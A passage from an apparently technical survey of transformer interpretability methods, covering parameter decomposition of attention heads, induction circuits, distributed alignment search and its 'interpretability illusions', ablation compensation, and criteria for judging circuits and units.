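Here p is a positive exponent and F_c is the sum of g_c^p over all positions in the batch. The earlier version had no adversarial or frequency loss.

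Requiring that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination is stricter than requiring that they be removable all together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so they would count as unneeded if they were only tested together. Removing just one shifts the logit by 3, so under the stricter rule both count as needed. The rule also excludes a decomposition that has a separate subcomponent for every training text and switches on only the one for the current text. Such a lookup table would reproduce every output, but its subcomponents would interfere with one another when random masks switched on several at once.

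### A toy model of induction

The toy models in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* contain no attention. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to transformers and tried it on an induction task. They trained a two-layer, attention-only model with one head per layer. Each training sequence consisted of random tokens and a marker token that appeared twice, at a random position and at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker.

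| Matrix | Position where its subcomponents are needed | Distinct subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | Token after the first marker | 1 |
| First-layer key | Mainly the first marker | 1 |
| First-layer value | First marker | 1 |
| Second-layer query | Final marker | 1 |
| Second-layer key | Token after the first marker | 1 |
| Second-layer value | Token after the first marker | 11, about 5 at a time |

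The standard induction circuit uses each matrix at these positions. Christensen and Smith checked the first layer by removing the positional information from the query of the token after the marker. That token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09, so the match depends on position, as it should in a previous-token head.

The counts also show how much easier this task is than ordinary induction. A single value subcomponent in the first layer writes along one direction, so it can pass on only one number per position. That is enough to record whether the previous token was the marker, but not which of many words it was. The second layer's values have to distinguish 128 possible answers, and the method needed 11 subcomponents for them. A model that completes "lamp river ... lamp" with "river", whatever word replaces "lamp", would also need many subcomponents for matching, which is consistent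 with the difficulty He and colleagues had in shrinking queries and keys.

With only the needed subcomponents, the toy model's output was almost identical to the original's (a loss of about 0.0001). A truncated singular value decomposition required more directions to do as well. The first layer's attention pattern matched much less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer, probably because training compared outputs only at the final position, which most of the first layer's attention never affects. A decomposition judged by outputs can therefore describe the circuit accurately while misrepresenting much of what the head does elsewhere.

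### How much of a language model the pieces reproduce

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* studies a model with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding and unembedding matrices. The paper splits the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 of these remained in use, and an average token position needed about 205 of those, or 2.1 per cent.

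They measured the loss on ordinary text after various removals and reported what share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents scaled by random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
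| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model. Most of the error comes from discarding the subcomponents that the auxiliary network classed as unneeded. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.99 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 24 per cent. The only other figure of this kind that the researchers know of is a recovery of 10 per cent after an SAE replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they warn that the measure may not compare well across models.

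Adversarial removals do far more damage. The researchers used gradient ascent to search for the most harmful masks that the importances allow. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore severely degrades the model's predictions.

The researchers doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up many tiny disturbances that no realistic experiment would combine. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might actually perform. The results with random masks are fairly reassuring, since typical combinations raised the loss by only 0.13. Selecting pieces by optimisation is riskier, because the search may favour the unusual combinations.

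One of their case studies shows this risk. On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" and found one with six. When they removed all the others, the probability rose to 0.895. When they instead applied adversarial masks to the others, it fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such masks had 150 subcomponents, and the masks still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six are enough to produce "her", but the full model also contains mechanisms that promote other words, and the subcomponents outside the six help suppress them.

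### Previous-token attention as one pair of pieces

A query matrix in this model covers all six heads in its layer. Each of its subcomponents reads one direction v_c, and its output vector u_c divides into six slices, one per head. Key subcomponents have the same form. The score in head h is therefore a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent c and one key subcomponent c′:

score^h_ij = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c · x_i) (u^h_cᵀ R_τ u^h_c′) (v_c′ · x_j)

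R_τ is the rotation that the model's rotary position encoding applies to tokens τ positions apart. The middle bracket depends only on the weights and τ, so one can calculate it without running the model on any text. The second attention layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 query-key pairs.

Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are the largest in that layer, and the model needs them at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions. The middle bracket for this pair is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, so a single pair can favour the previous token wherever it is. In GPT-2 small, which has no such rotation, one query direction and one key direction could not do this alone.

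The researchers tested the pair in two ways. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made no visible difference. They also subtracted only this pair's term from the attention scores, and attention to the recent past disappeared.

Subtracting one pair's term is more specific than removing query subcomponent 316, because 316 also pairs with other key subcomponents. With key subcomponent 119, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Subcomponent 119 is needed at 16 per cent of positions, mostly punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". Removing the query subcomponent disables both behaviours, while subtracting one pair's term disables only one of them.

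The importance of a query subcomponent can also depend on tokens elsewhere in the text. Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", because it matches two key subcomponents that respond to those words. Without a matching key, the query has little effect on where the heads attend, however strongly the subcomponent responds.

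### Weight in every head

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the spread of most query and key subcomponents over all six heads "weak evidence" that the heads compute something together. This evidence deserves even less weight because training penalises the number of subcomponents needed. If six heads read the same direction at the same positions, one subcomponent spanning all six incurs a smaller penalty than six separate ones, even if each head uses the information in a different computation. The spread may therefore show only that the heads have an input in common.

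The amount of weight a subcomponent has in each head is more informative than whether it has any there. Query subcomponent 308 is concentrated in two heads and negligible in the other four, so the method does not spread every subcomponent evenly across heads.

For previous-token attention, the ablation is much better evidence, since removing one subcomponent changed where several heads attended. The researchers also compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read and write, and found about as much overlap between heads as between random matrices. They take this as a weak sign that the heads move different information from the same position, perhaps because several heads can read more of the information there than one can. If so, the pair of subcomponents is the right unit for intervening on where the heads attend, but not on what they move.

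The "princess" example has a similar division in the last layer. A value subcomponent carries the information that the previous word was female, and the query and key subcomponents that move this information are active almost everywhere. Editing the value subcomponent should affect gender, while editing the query or key subcomponent would also disturb whatever else moves from the previous token.

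These results don't show that heads jointly compute something no single head could produce, as in the "keep it under wraps" example of attention superposition. The ablation measured attention patterns, not effects on the output. One could test for joint computation by removing the pair's contribution from one head at a time, then from all of them together, and comparing how the output changes.

Induction in this model is still largely unexplored. The paper does not examine how subcomponents interact across attention layers. Its method for grouping subcomponents into larger units uses only how often two subcomponents are needed at the same position. In a sequence such as "lamp river ... lamp", an induction head's query acts at the final "lamp" and its key at "river", so the method could miss that the query and key subcomponents belong together.

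### Editing the induction head in the IOI circuit

A different kind of decomposition has reached an induction head in a standard pretrained model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a matrix can be split in many ways and that the model's activations should narrow the choice. They learn activation features and weight components together, and one on/off gate g_c controls both members of each pair. The main loss compares the matrix's own output with the sum of the active components:

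‖W x − Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c‖²

A second loss requires the same gates to reconstruct the residual stream. The components do not have to add up to W, and training does not remove them in random or adversarial combinations. Cao and colleagues tried adding losses to impose such constraints and found mixed or harmful effects.

One decomposition of GPT-2 small splits all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components. In head 5.5, an induction head in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, query component 164 is active on names and key component 5897 is active on tokens that follow names. Removing both components from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern.

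The edit shows that the pattern depends on these components, but they cannot do the whole match alone. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", the second "John" should attend to "went", which followed the first "John", not to "and", which followed "Mary". Both "and" and "went" follow a name, so the pair of components raises both attention scores. Something else in the head has to distinguish John from Mary. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the component represents "token following a name" rather than the more specific "token after John", and suggest that some mechanisms need a finer decomposition.

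The edit is also less precise than it sounds. Each query matrix in GPT-2 small serves all 12 heads in its layer, so removing a component from the whole matrix could change heads other than 5.5. During training, component 164 contributed only where its gate was open, but the edit to the fixed weights has no gate, so subtracting u vᵀ affects every position where v · x is not zero. And since the components need not add up to W, the subtraction may add something to the matrix as well as remove something.

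Cao and colleagues have evidence that such edits can be selective. They removed the components of one layer's attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B that had the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature. The change in that feature relative to the others was 6.7 times as large as when they removed random components.

One output component of head 5.5, which a separate probe linked to induction, was among the strongest inputs to two value components of the S-inhibition head 8.6. Another strong input came from head 3.0, which detects repeated names. The input rankings combine how often two components are active together with how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads, so they suggest a connection without testing it. Removing one query and one key component from head 8.6's weights suppressed the attention that S-inhibition relies on.

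In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the Goodfire method did badly on larger models. They asked a language model to pick out which of five texts did not activate a component, a test that guessing would pass 20 per cent of the time. The language model succeeded 57 per cent of the time for their own components in Qwen-3-8B and 22 per cent for Goodfire's. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 62 and 20 per cent. However, they tested only one matrix per model, and only the Qwen matrix belongs to an attention layer. Goodfire's low scores may reflect unsuitable training settings as much as a limit of the method.

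### Whether the same pieces return

If subcomponents are real parts of a model, repeating the decomposition from a different random start should find them again. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) cite a comparison for Goodfire's four-layer model in which pairing each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from another run gave an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions written and 0.51 for the directions read.

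A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That is well above chance, since the best match among 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.12. But it is far below what we would see if the same pieces had been recovered. The average could come from a mixture of near-perfect matches and failures.

Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a toy model containing a two-dimensional identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. The method correctly found two subcomponents, both needed on almost every input. Only their sum is determined, so another run could split the matrix along two other directions. For mechanisms that need several dimensions, it would be fairer to compare the spaces that groups of subcomponents span than to compare individual subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use is more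 stable than their directions. It stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the Goodfire researchers varied the number available eightfold.

Vigouroux and Sharkey got better agreement between runs on a much narrower problem. Their version decomposes only the parts of each weight matrix needed for chosen inputs and leaves the rest as a single remainder. On the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the four-layer model completes with "np" and "pd", two runs agreed strongly, especially on the directions read, and somewhat less on the directions written by query and key subcomponents. Softmax may be part of the reason, because any part of a query that raises the scores of all sources equally has no effect, so training doesn't push different runs toward the same version of it.

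They also tried an edit that the training does not optimise for. In a 12-layer model, they found two value subcomponents that copy information from the second-to-last token to the last, one specific to "numpy" and the other to "pandas". They swapped and rescaled the two subcomponents' write directions and left their read directions unchanged. They did the same for a pair of subcomponents in an MLP. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and their predictions on most other text hardly changed. They had picked these two pairs in advance and tried no others.

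This kind of exchange is less likely to happen by accident than a loss of performance, because damage to the model would not produce the other library's abbreviation. But it doesn't show that the decomposition is complete. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that if a model has two mechanisms that each suffice for a prediction, training can reproduce the output with only one of them and leave the other in the remainder.

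## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

A search for a direction in an activation can find one that produces the expected output when a researcher patches it, even though the model does not use that direction on ordinary text. A parameter decomposition has the opposite risk of missing a mechanism that the model has.

### Distributed alignment search

In distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, a researcher starts with a variable that the model might compute. In the IOI task, this could be whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. The method then looks for a direction that carries the variable, using the patch

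h_b + (d · h_s − d · h_b) d

Here h_b is the activation in the base run, h_s is the activation at the same place in a run on a source prompt, and d is a unit vector. The patch replaces the component of h_b along d with that of h_s and leaves the rest of h_b unchanged.

Gradient descent adjusts d over many pairs of prompts until the patched runs give the outputs the hypothesis predicts. The patch should make the model prefer the wrong name if the two prompts mention the names in opposite orders, and leave the answer unchanged if the order is the same. The training objective depends only on the output, so it does not require the model itself to use d.

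### Combining two ineffective directions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. No later component reads the first, and the second determines the output. The activation is (0, 0) on the base prompt and (2, 0) on the source prompt.

| Part replaced | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
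| Diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The two activations differ by √2 along the diagonal, so the diagonal patch adds (1, 1). The prompts differ in the first coordinate, and the patch uses that difference to change the second, which affects the output. Neither prompt produces the activation (1, 1).

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant, and they call the patch's apparent success an interpretability illusion. They found an example in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, where the layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little.

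Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed. At 100 per cent the difference is zero, and at 200 per cent it is fully reversed.

| Part replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
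|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that is read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output matrix determines which part of the hidden activation is read. It maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. For the residual stream, the researchers approximated the part that is read using the query matrices of the three main name movers.

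Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the part of it that the output matrix ignores was removed. A direction with an even stronger effect existed after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, so such a direction can exist whatever the MLP has learned.

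They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because all earlier contributions to the last position pass through it and none can bypass the patch. The S-inhibition heads write along the direction they found there, which also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive.

Makelov and colleagues expect similar illusions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLPs between a previous-token head and an induction head fit this description. Patching along a learned direction in one of them might redirect the induction head even if the MLP has no part in induction. In the network that Gibson and colleagues studied, however, the MLP does carry the record of the previous state. Patching the MLP's whole output would help distinguish these cases, because it should redirect the head only if the MLP normally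 carries the signal.

Weight edits can mislead in the same way. ROME, a method for changing a fact that a model recalls, adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated these edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the intervention had almost no effect. So a successful edit is not evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

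### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the term "illusion". Earlier layers often produce variation that later weights ignore, so even a direction the model uses may have a large component that those weights ignore.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is always 0, so the output is x and the third unit carries it. Patching the third unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part it reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the part that is read gives an output of 1.8, so a test based on that patch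 would reject the third unit even though it carries the signal.

That result depends on leaving the shorter vector at its reduced length. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling it to length one would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues constructed as an illusion, also passes. Because the network has only one output, the part of any direction that is read points along (0, 2, 1). The network is therefore a poor test of a method meant for an MLP whose output matrix reads 768 dimensions.

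Wu and colleagues also question the IOI result, because patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can remove half of a tiny preference with no practical effect, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in IOI is about 3.5, so removing half of it is a substantial change. As Makelov and colleagues argue, when several components contribute to an answer, one can matter without being able to reverse the answer alone.

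In their reply, Wu and colleagues learned a direction in the output of a single head in layer 8, and patching it never changed the answer. Patching a direction in the layer's combined attention output changed the answer in about 48 per cent of cases. They conclude that the heads carry the name's position jointly. That may be right, but their measure counts only changed answers, so patching a head could remove a third of the logit difference and still score zero.

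Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned and tested a direction on the same pair of facts to make GPT2-XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". That direction may only make the model produce "Rome". Training on many pairs and testing on new ones would avoid this problem. The IOI experiment already did so, testing on new names, objects and sentence templates.

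The remaining disagreement is about how to describe an activation whose parts cancel. In the two-coordinate example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output by −1. One could therefore say that the activation contains two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it unlikely as a general explanation. Their result with random weights supports their view, since one would not expect random matrices to contain a learned pair of opposing signals. And if two signals always cancel on ordinary prompts, neither helps explain the model's answers to those prompts.

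### Effects larger than the whole activation

Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes,

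effect of patching along d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of replacing the activation along each direction in a full orthogonal set add up to w · Δ, the effect of replacing the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the others have a negative combined effect. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), replacing the whole activation has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.21, and the direction orthogonal to it has an effect of about −0.21. The two-coordinate illusion is the extreme case, in which Δ and w are orthogonal.

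Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how often DAS produces such excesses across 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last layer's output at the final position, where replacing the whole vector must reproduce the full difference in output between the two prompts. Directions trained with the usual cross-entropy loss exceeded this difference in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and their median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained directions to match the actual difference, the effect missed it by a median of 3 per cent.

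Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises, even beyond the probability that the source prompt itself would produce.

In six of the smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At 4,300 of these, patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another position. The DAS effects there were mostly small, with a median of 4 per cent of the full difference, but a map of DAS results alone would mark all 4,300 as relevant.

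Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of every learned direction next to the effect of replacing the whole activation. This comparison can show that a direction has the larger effect, but not whether it is the right direction. In the three-unit network, the constructed illusion has the same effect as replacing the whole activation, so the comparison would not detect it. The IOI direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, yet there is independent evidence that the model uses it.

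### Changing attention without a difference that the head reads

Patching along a learned direction can also change where a later head attends. In the earlier example, suppose the head's attention score for a position rises by 6 for each unit of the second coordinate and does not depend on the first. If the head gives that position an attention weight of 0.01, replacing the whole activation leaves the weight unchanged, because the second coordinate is zero in both prompts. The diagonal patch raises the second coordinate by 1 and the score by 6, so the weight rises to about 0.80 and the head copies about 80 times as much from that position.

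Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a general version for heads in the first layer that reads the patched activation. If a is the gradient of the score, replacing the whole activation changes the score by about a · Δ, while the best single direction can raise it by

½ (a · Δ + ‖a‖ ‖Δ‖)

When the head reads none of the difference between the prompts, a · Δ is zero, but the second term can still be large.

Repeating each patch with all later attention weights frozen at their base-run values separates the two paths. Any remaining effect must travel through the content that heads move or through other components. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced about a tenth of the full difference in output. Patching only the DAS direction produced 86 per cent of it, which fell to 9 per cent with attention frozen.

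Across all layers and positions in the six models, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the excess over whole-activation patching, but only 10 per cent of the effect of whole-activation patching itself. The proof explains how such a change in attention can arise but is a poor predictor of where. In the film-review example, the rise appeared mainly in later layers, which the proof does not cover.

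A real effect can disappear when attention is frozen. A previous-token head's effect on induction would, because it acts through the induction head's attention. A spurious effect can also survive freezing. In another sentence, a learned direction at the word "very" produced 49 per cent of the full difference, although the whole activation had almost no effect there, and freezing attention removed only 12 per cent of the direction's effect. Researchers therefore need to compare the direction with the whole activation to identify the excess effect, and to freeze attention to see how much of that excess acts through it.

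### Moving a head's state to another prompt

An activation may affect the model's output on its own prompt without containing the information a researcher thinks it does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times.

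Quirke first tested whether ablating a head damaged one kind of task more than the others, whether a simple classifier could identify the task from the head's output, and whether restoring the head's original output on the same prompt repaired the damage from ablation. These are common tests of a head's role, and a head that passes all three may look like the place where the model represents, for instance, whether to add or subtract.

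If an attention head's output represents the operation, patching that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke compared such patches with controls in which the source prompt required the same computation as the target or had the same answer, and with random changes of matching size. The controls matter because an activation can carry a lot of information about its prompt besides the operation.

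Ablating five selected heads in Qwen lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the most important of these heads within the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it. When Quirke patched this head from an addition prompt (the source) into a subtraction prompt (the target), the log probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209. But patching from a source that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the patch did not specifically transfer addition.

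| Task and head | Damage repaired within the prompt | Change in log probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Times, Qwen, layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Digits, Llama, layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Comparison, Llama, layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Comparison, Llama, layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Dates, Mistral, layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

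No head given the full transfer test cleanly transferred a computation. The Qwen head is in the first layer, where heads can read only the input tokens and their positions, so it may gather words that later layers use without representing the operation those layers select.

Two experiments checked whether the method could detect a transferable state. Adding a known function vector to an incomplete Qwen prompt raised success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 per cent, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, patching along a learned direction overrode the instruction in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the best random control. This worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two had not formed a strong compact state to transfer.

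The negative results are limited. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, used 25 prompts for each kind of task, and reported the statistics incompletely. When a prompt explicitly asks for subtraction, other components still carry that request, and one head may be too weak to override it. The vision-language experiment by Gandikota and colleagues shows that transfer can succeed with a larger group of heads.

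What a patch should transfer depends on which part of the head the researcher patches. Patching an induction head's output from "lamp river seven coat lamp" into a new text should make "river" more likely, while patching its query should make the head attend to whatever followed "lamp" in the new text. A successful output patch would not show that the head can find that token.

### When other heads compensate

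Ablation can produce the opposite error. A head may contribute a lot to the answer, but removing it has little effect because later components compensate. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, which act somewhat like the main name movers. Makelov and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which McGrath and colleagues found that normally inactive components in large language models can become active when researchers ablate an earlier one.

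Suppose a name mover head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head adds nothing while the name mover works but adds 2 when the name mover is ablated. Ablating the name mover then lowers the logit difference by 1. If the researcher also holds the later head at its original output, the logit difference falls by 3. The drop of 1 measures how much the model's answer depends on the name mover once the rest of the model has responded, while the drop of 3 measures how much the name mover contributes in an undisturbed run.

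Measuring both is therefore better than treating a small ablation effect as evidence of a small role. Kamath and colleagues in effect measured both in their "Aunt Sally" experiment.

Normalisation can also compensate for the removal of a head. Suppose the final vector is (6, 8), with the first coordinate pointing towards the answer. The vector's length is 10, so the first coordinate becomes 0.6 after normalisation. If removing a head lowers that coordinate from 6 to 3, dividing by the old length would give 0.3. But the vector is now shorter, and dividing by its new length gives about 0.35. To measure the head's original contribution, the researcher has to hold the original length fixed, as well as the outputs of later components.

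Compensation differs from redundancy, in which heads do the same job but don't change when one of them is removed. Either could explain the weak ablation effects that Saldaña Ulloa found in GPT-2 models. Comparing later heads' outputs before and after the ablation would show whether they compensate, and removing several induction heads together would test for redundancy.

### Combinations that no prompt produces

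Even ordinary patching can create a state that the model would not reach on its own, because it combines activations from two real runs. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole activations at an adjective and a verb in one of two middle layers. The output changed by 120 to 122 per cent of the difference between the prompts, which took it past the source run's output.

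Patching a head's attention pattern without its values creates another kind of mixture. In "gate river seven coat lamp", there is no earlier "lamp" to match. Patching in the pattern from "lamp river seven coat lamp" makes the induction head attend to "river" anyway, where the value contains a record that the previous token was "gate". When a standard induction head makes a match on ordinary text, the record at the position it attends to agrees with the current token, but here the record is "gate" and the current token is "lamp".

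The mismatched record does no harm if later components read only the copied word. In the small models where researchers measured V-composition, the record had little effect through the value, but in a larger model a later head or MLP might respond to it. The risk is greatest when attention and content normally change together.

The size of an edit does not reliably reveal whether a patch is illusory. A DAS patch cannot be larger than the difference between the two activations, and the illusory patch in the two-coordinate example is smaller than that difference.

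Resample ablation reduces the problem, especially when a researcher repeats it with many source prompts so that no single unusual combination determines the result. But even though the replacement activation is natural on its own, it may still conflict with the rest of the run. Matched prompts reduce such conflicts because they differ as little as possible apart from the variable under study.

A control can measure the disturbance that mixing causes. The researcher takes two prompts in which the induction head should attend to "river" but the unrelated words around it differ, and patches the attention pattern from one prompt into the other. The model's answer should stay the same. If it changes, mixing may also have caused a similar change in the main experiment.

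Sometimes an ordinary prompt produces the desired combination, so the patched run can be checked against it directly. On the prompt "lamp stone seven coat lamp", the unmodified model attends to position 2, where the content is "stone". A patched run that combines this attention and content should therefore give nearly the same answer as the unmodified model gives on that prompt.

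## Criteria for judging a unit

Controls like these can show that a particular patch went wrong, but not whether another kind of unit, such as a direction instead of a head, would have worked better. Comparing kinds of unit requires criteria that apply to all of them.

The survey by Mueller and colleagues compares units by how fine-grained they are, whether they are causal bottlenecks, and whether the model already contains them. The residual stream at the last position is a bottleneck, since nothing can bypass it, but it is too coarse to isolate what any one head did. Heads and neurons are already part of the model, but finding a direction that combines neurons usually requires training an extra component such as an SAE.

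### Exactness and separability

A set of units is exact if its members add up to the thing they divide. If y is a head's output and u_k is the contribution of unit k,

exactness = 1 − ‖y − Σ_k u_k‖² / ‖y‖²

A score of 1 means that the units leave nothing out. Heads are exact units of an attention layer, and singular directions are exact units of a head's output, while SAE features leave an error. Exactness is a weak requirement, because a head's components along any set of perpendicular directions covering the same space also add up to its output, even if the set is chosen at random. As with the split into selection and content, the sum is exact only up to the next softmax or normalisation.

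Two units are separable if one can change while the other stays the same. A researcher can always change attention weights or content alone by hand, so it is more useful to measure how much of the effect depends on changing both. This share is the product term, ΔA·ΔV, divided by the whole difference. In the earlier example with two sources, it was 2.1 out of 3.4, or 62 per cent. It is zero for two prompts that differ only in where the head attends, so separability depends on the prompts as well as the units.

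### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues introduced these three criteria for the IOI circuit, and they apply to a set of units, C. F(M) is the model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average after ablating everything outside C. A backslash means also ablating the units that follow it.

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of units in C.

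A circuit C is minimal if, for every unit v in C, there is a set K of other units in C for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Suppose that heads A and B do the same job, so the logit difference is 3 if either works and 0 if neither does. The circuit {A} is faithful, because its logit difference is also 3. But ablating A lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0 and leaves the whole model's at 3, so {A} is incomplete. The circuit {A, B} is both faithful and complete. Removing only B from it changes nothing, but removing B after A lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so B passes the minimality test.

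The number of possible sets K doubles with every unit, so nobody can try them all in a large circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use simpler measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Average KL divergence of the circuit's predictions from the model's |
| Sufficiency | Accuracy with everything outside the circuit ablated |
| Necessity | Accuracy with only the circuit ablated, where lower is better |
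| Minimality | Connections in the circuit divided by connections in the model |

Minimality here refers only to size, so {A} scores better than {A, B}. The necessity test would reveal the problem in this case, because the model still answers correctly without A.

### When a unit realises a variable

A circuit can pass all these tests while nobody knows what its parts stand for. Geiger and colleagues' work on causal abstraction, which they set out at length in 2025, deals with that question. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and pairs each variable with a unit in the model. The unit realises the variable if patching the unit changes the model's answer in the same way that setting the variable changes the algorithm's answer. For a base prompt b, a source prompt s, a unit U and a variable V,

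model(b, with U as it is on s) = algorithm(b, with V as it is on s)

The share of prompt pairs for which the two sides agree gives a score.

An algorithm for induction could have three variables: the word to look up, the position to copy from, and the word to copy. Let the base prompt be "lamp river seven coat lamp" and the source prompt "glass seven door tree seven". In the source, the last "seven" matches the second position, so the head attends to the third and copies "door". Patching an idealised induction head from the source into the base gives a different answer for each unit:

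| Unit patched at the last position | Variable it realises | Word favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | | river |
| Query | Word to look up | coat |
| Attention pattern | Position to copy from | seven |
| Output | Word to copy | door |

Someone who thinks the head's output represents a position would predict "seven", but the result is "door". All three patches stop the model from favouring "river", so a test that measured only damage to the original answer would not distinguish them.

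The equation has to hold on prompts that were not used to choose the unit. Even then, a learned direction may satisfy it through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as in the subspace illusion. The algorithm also isn't unique, since the same head would implement a shorter version that merges the first two variables into one step equally well.

### What the benchmark measures and found

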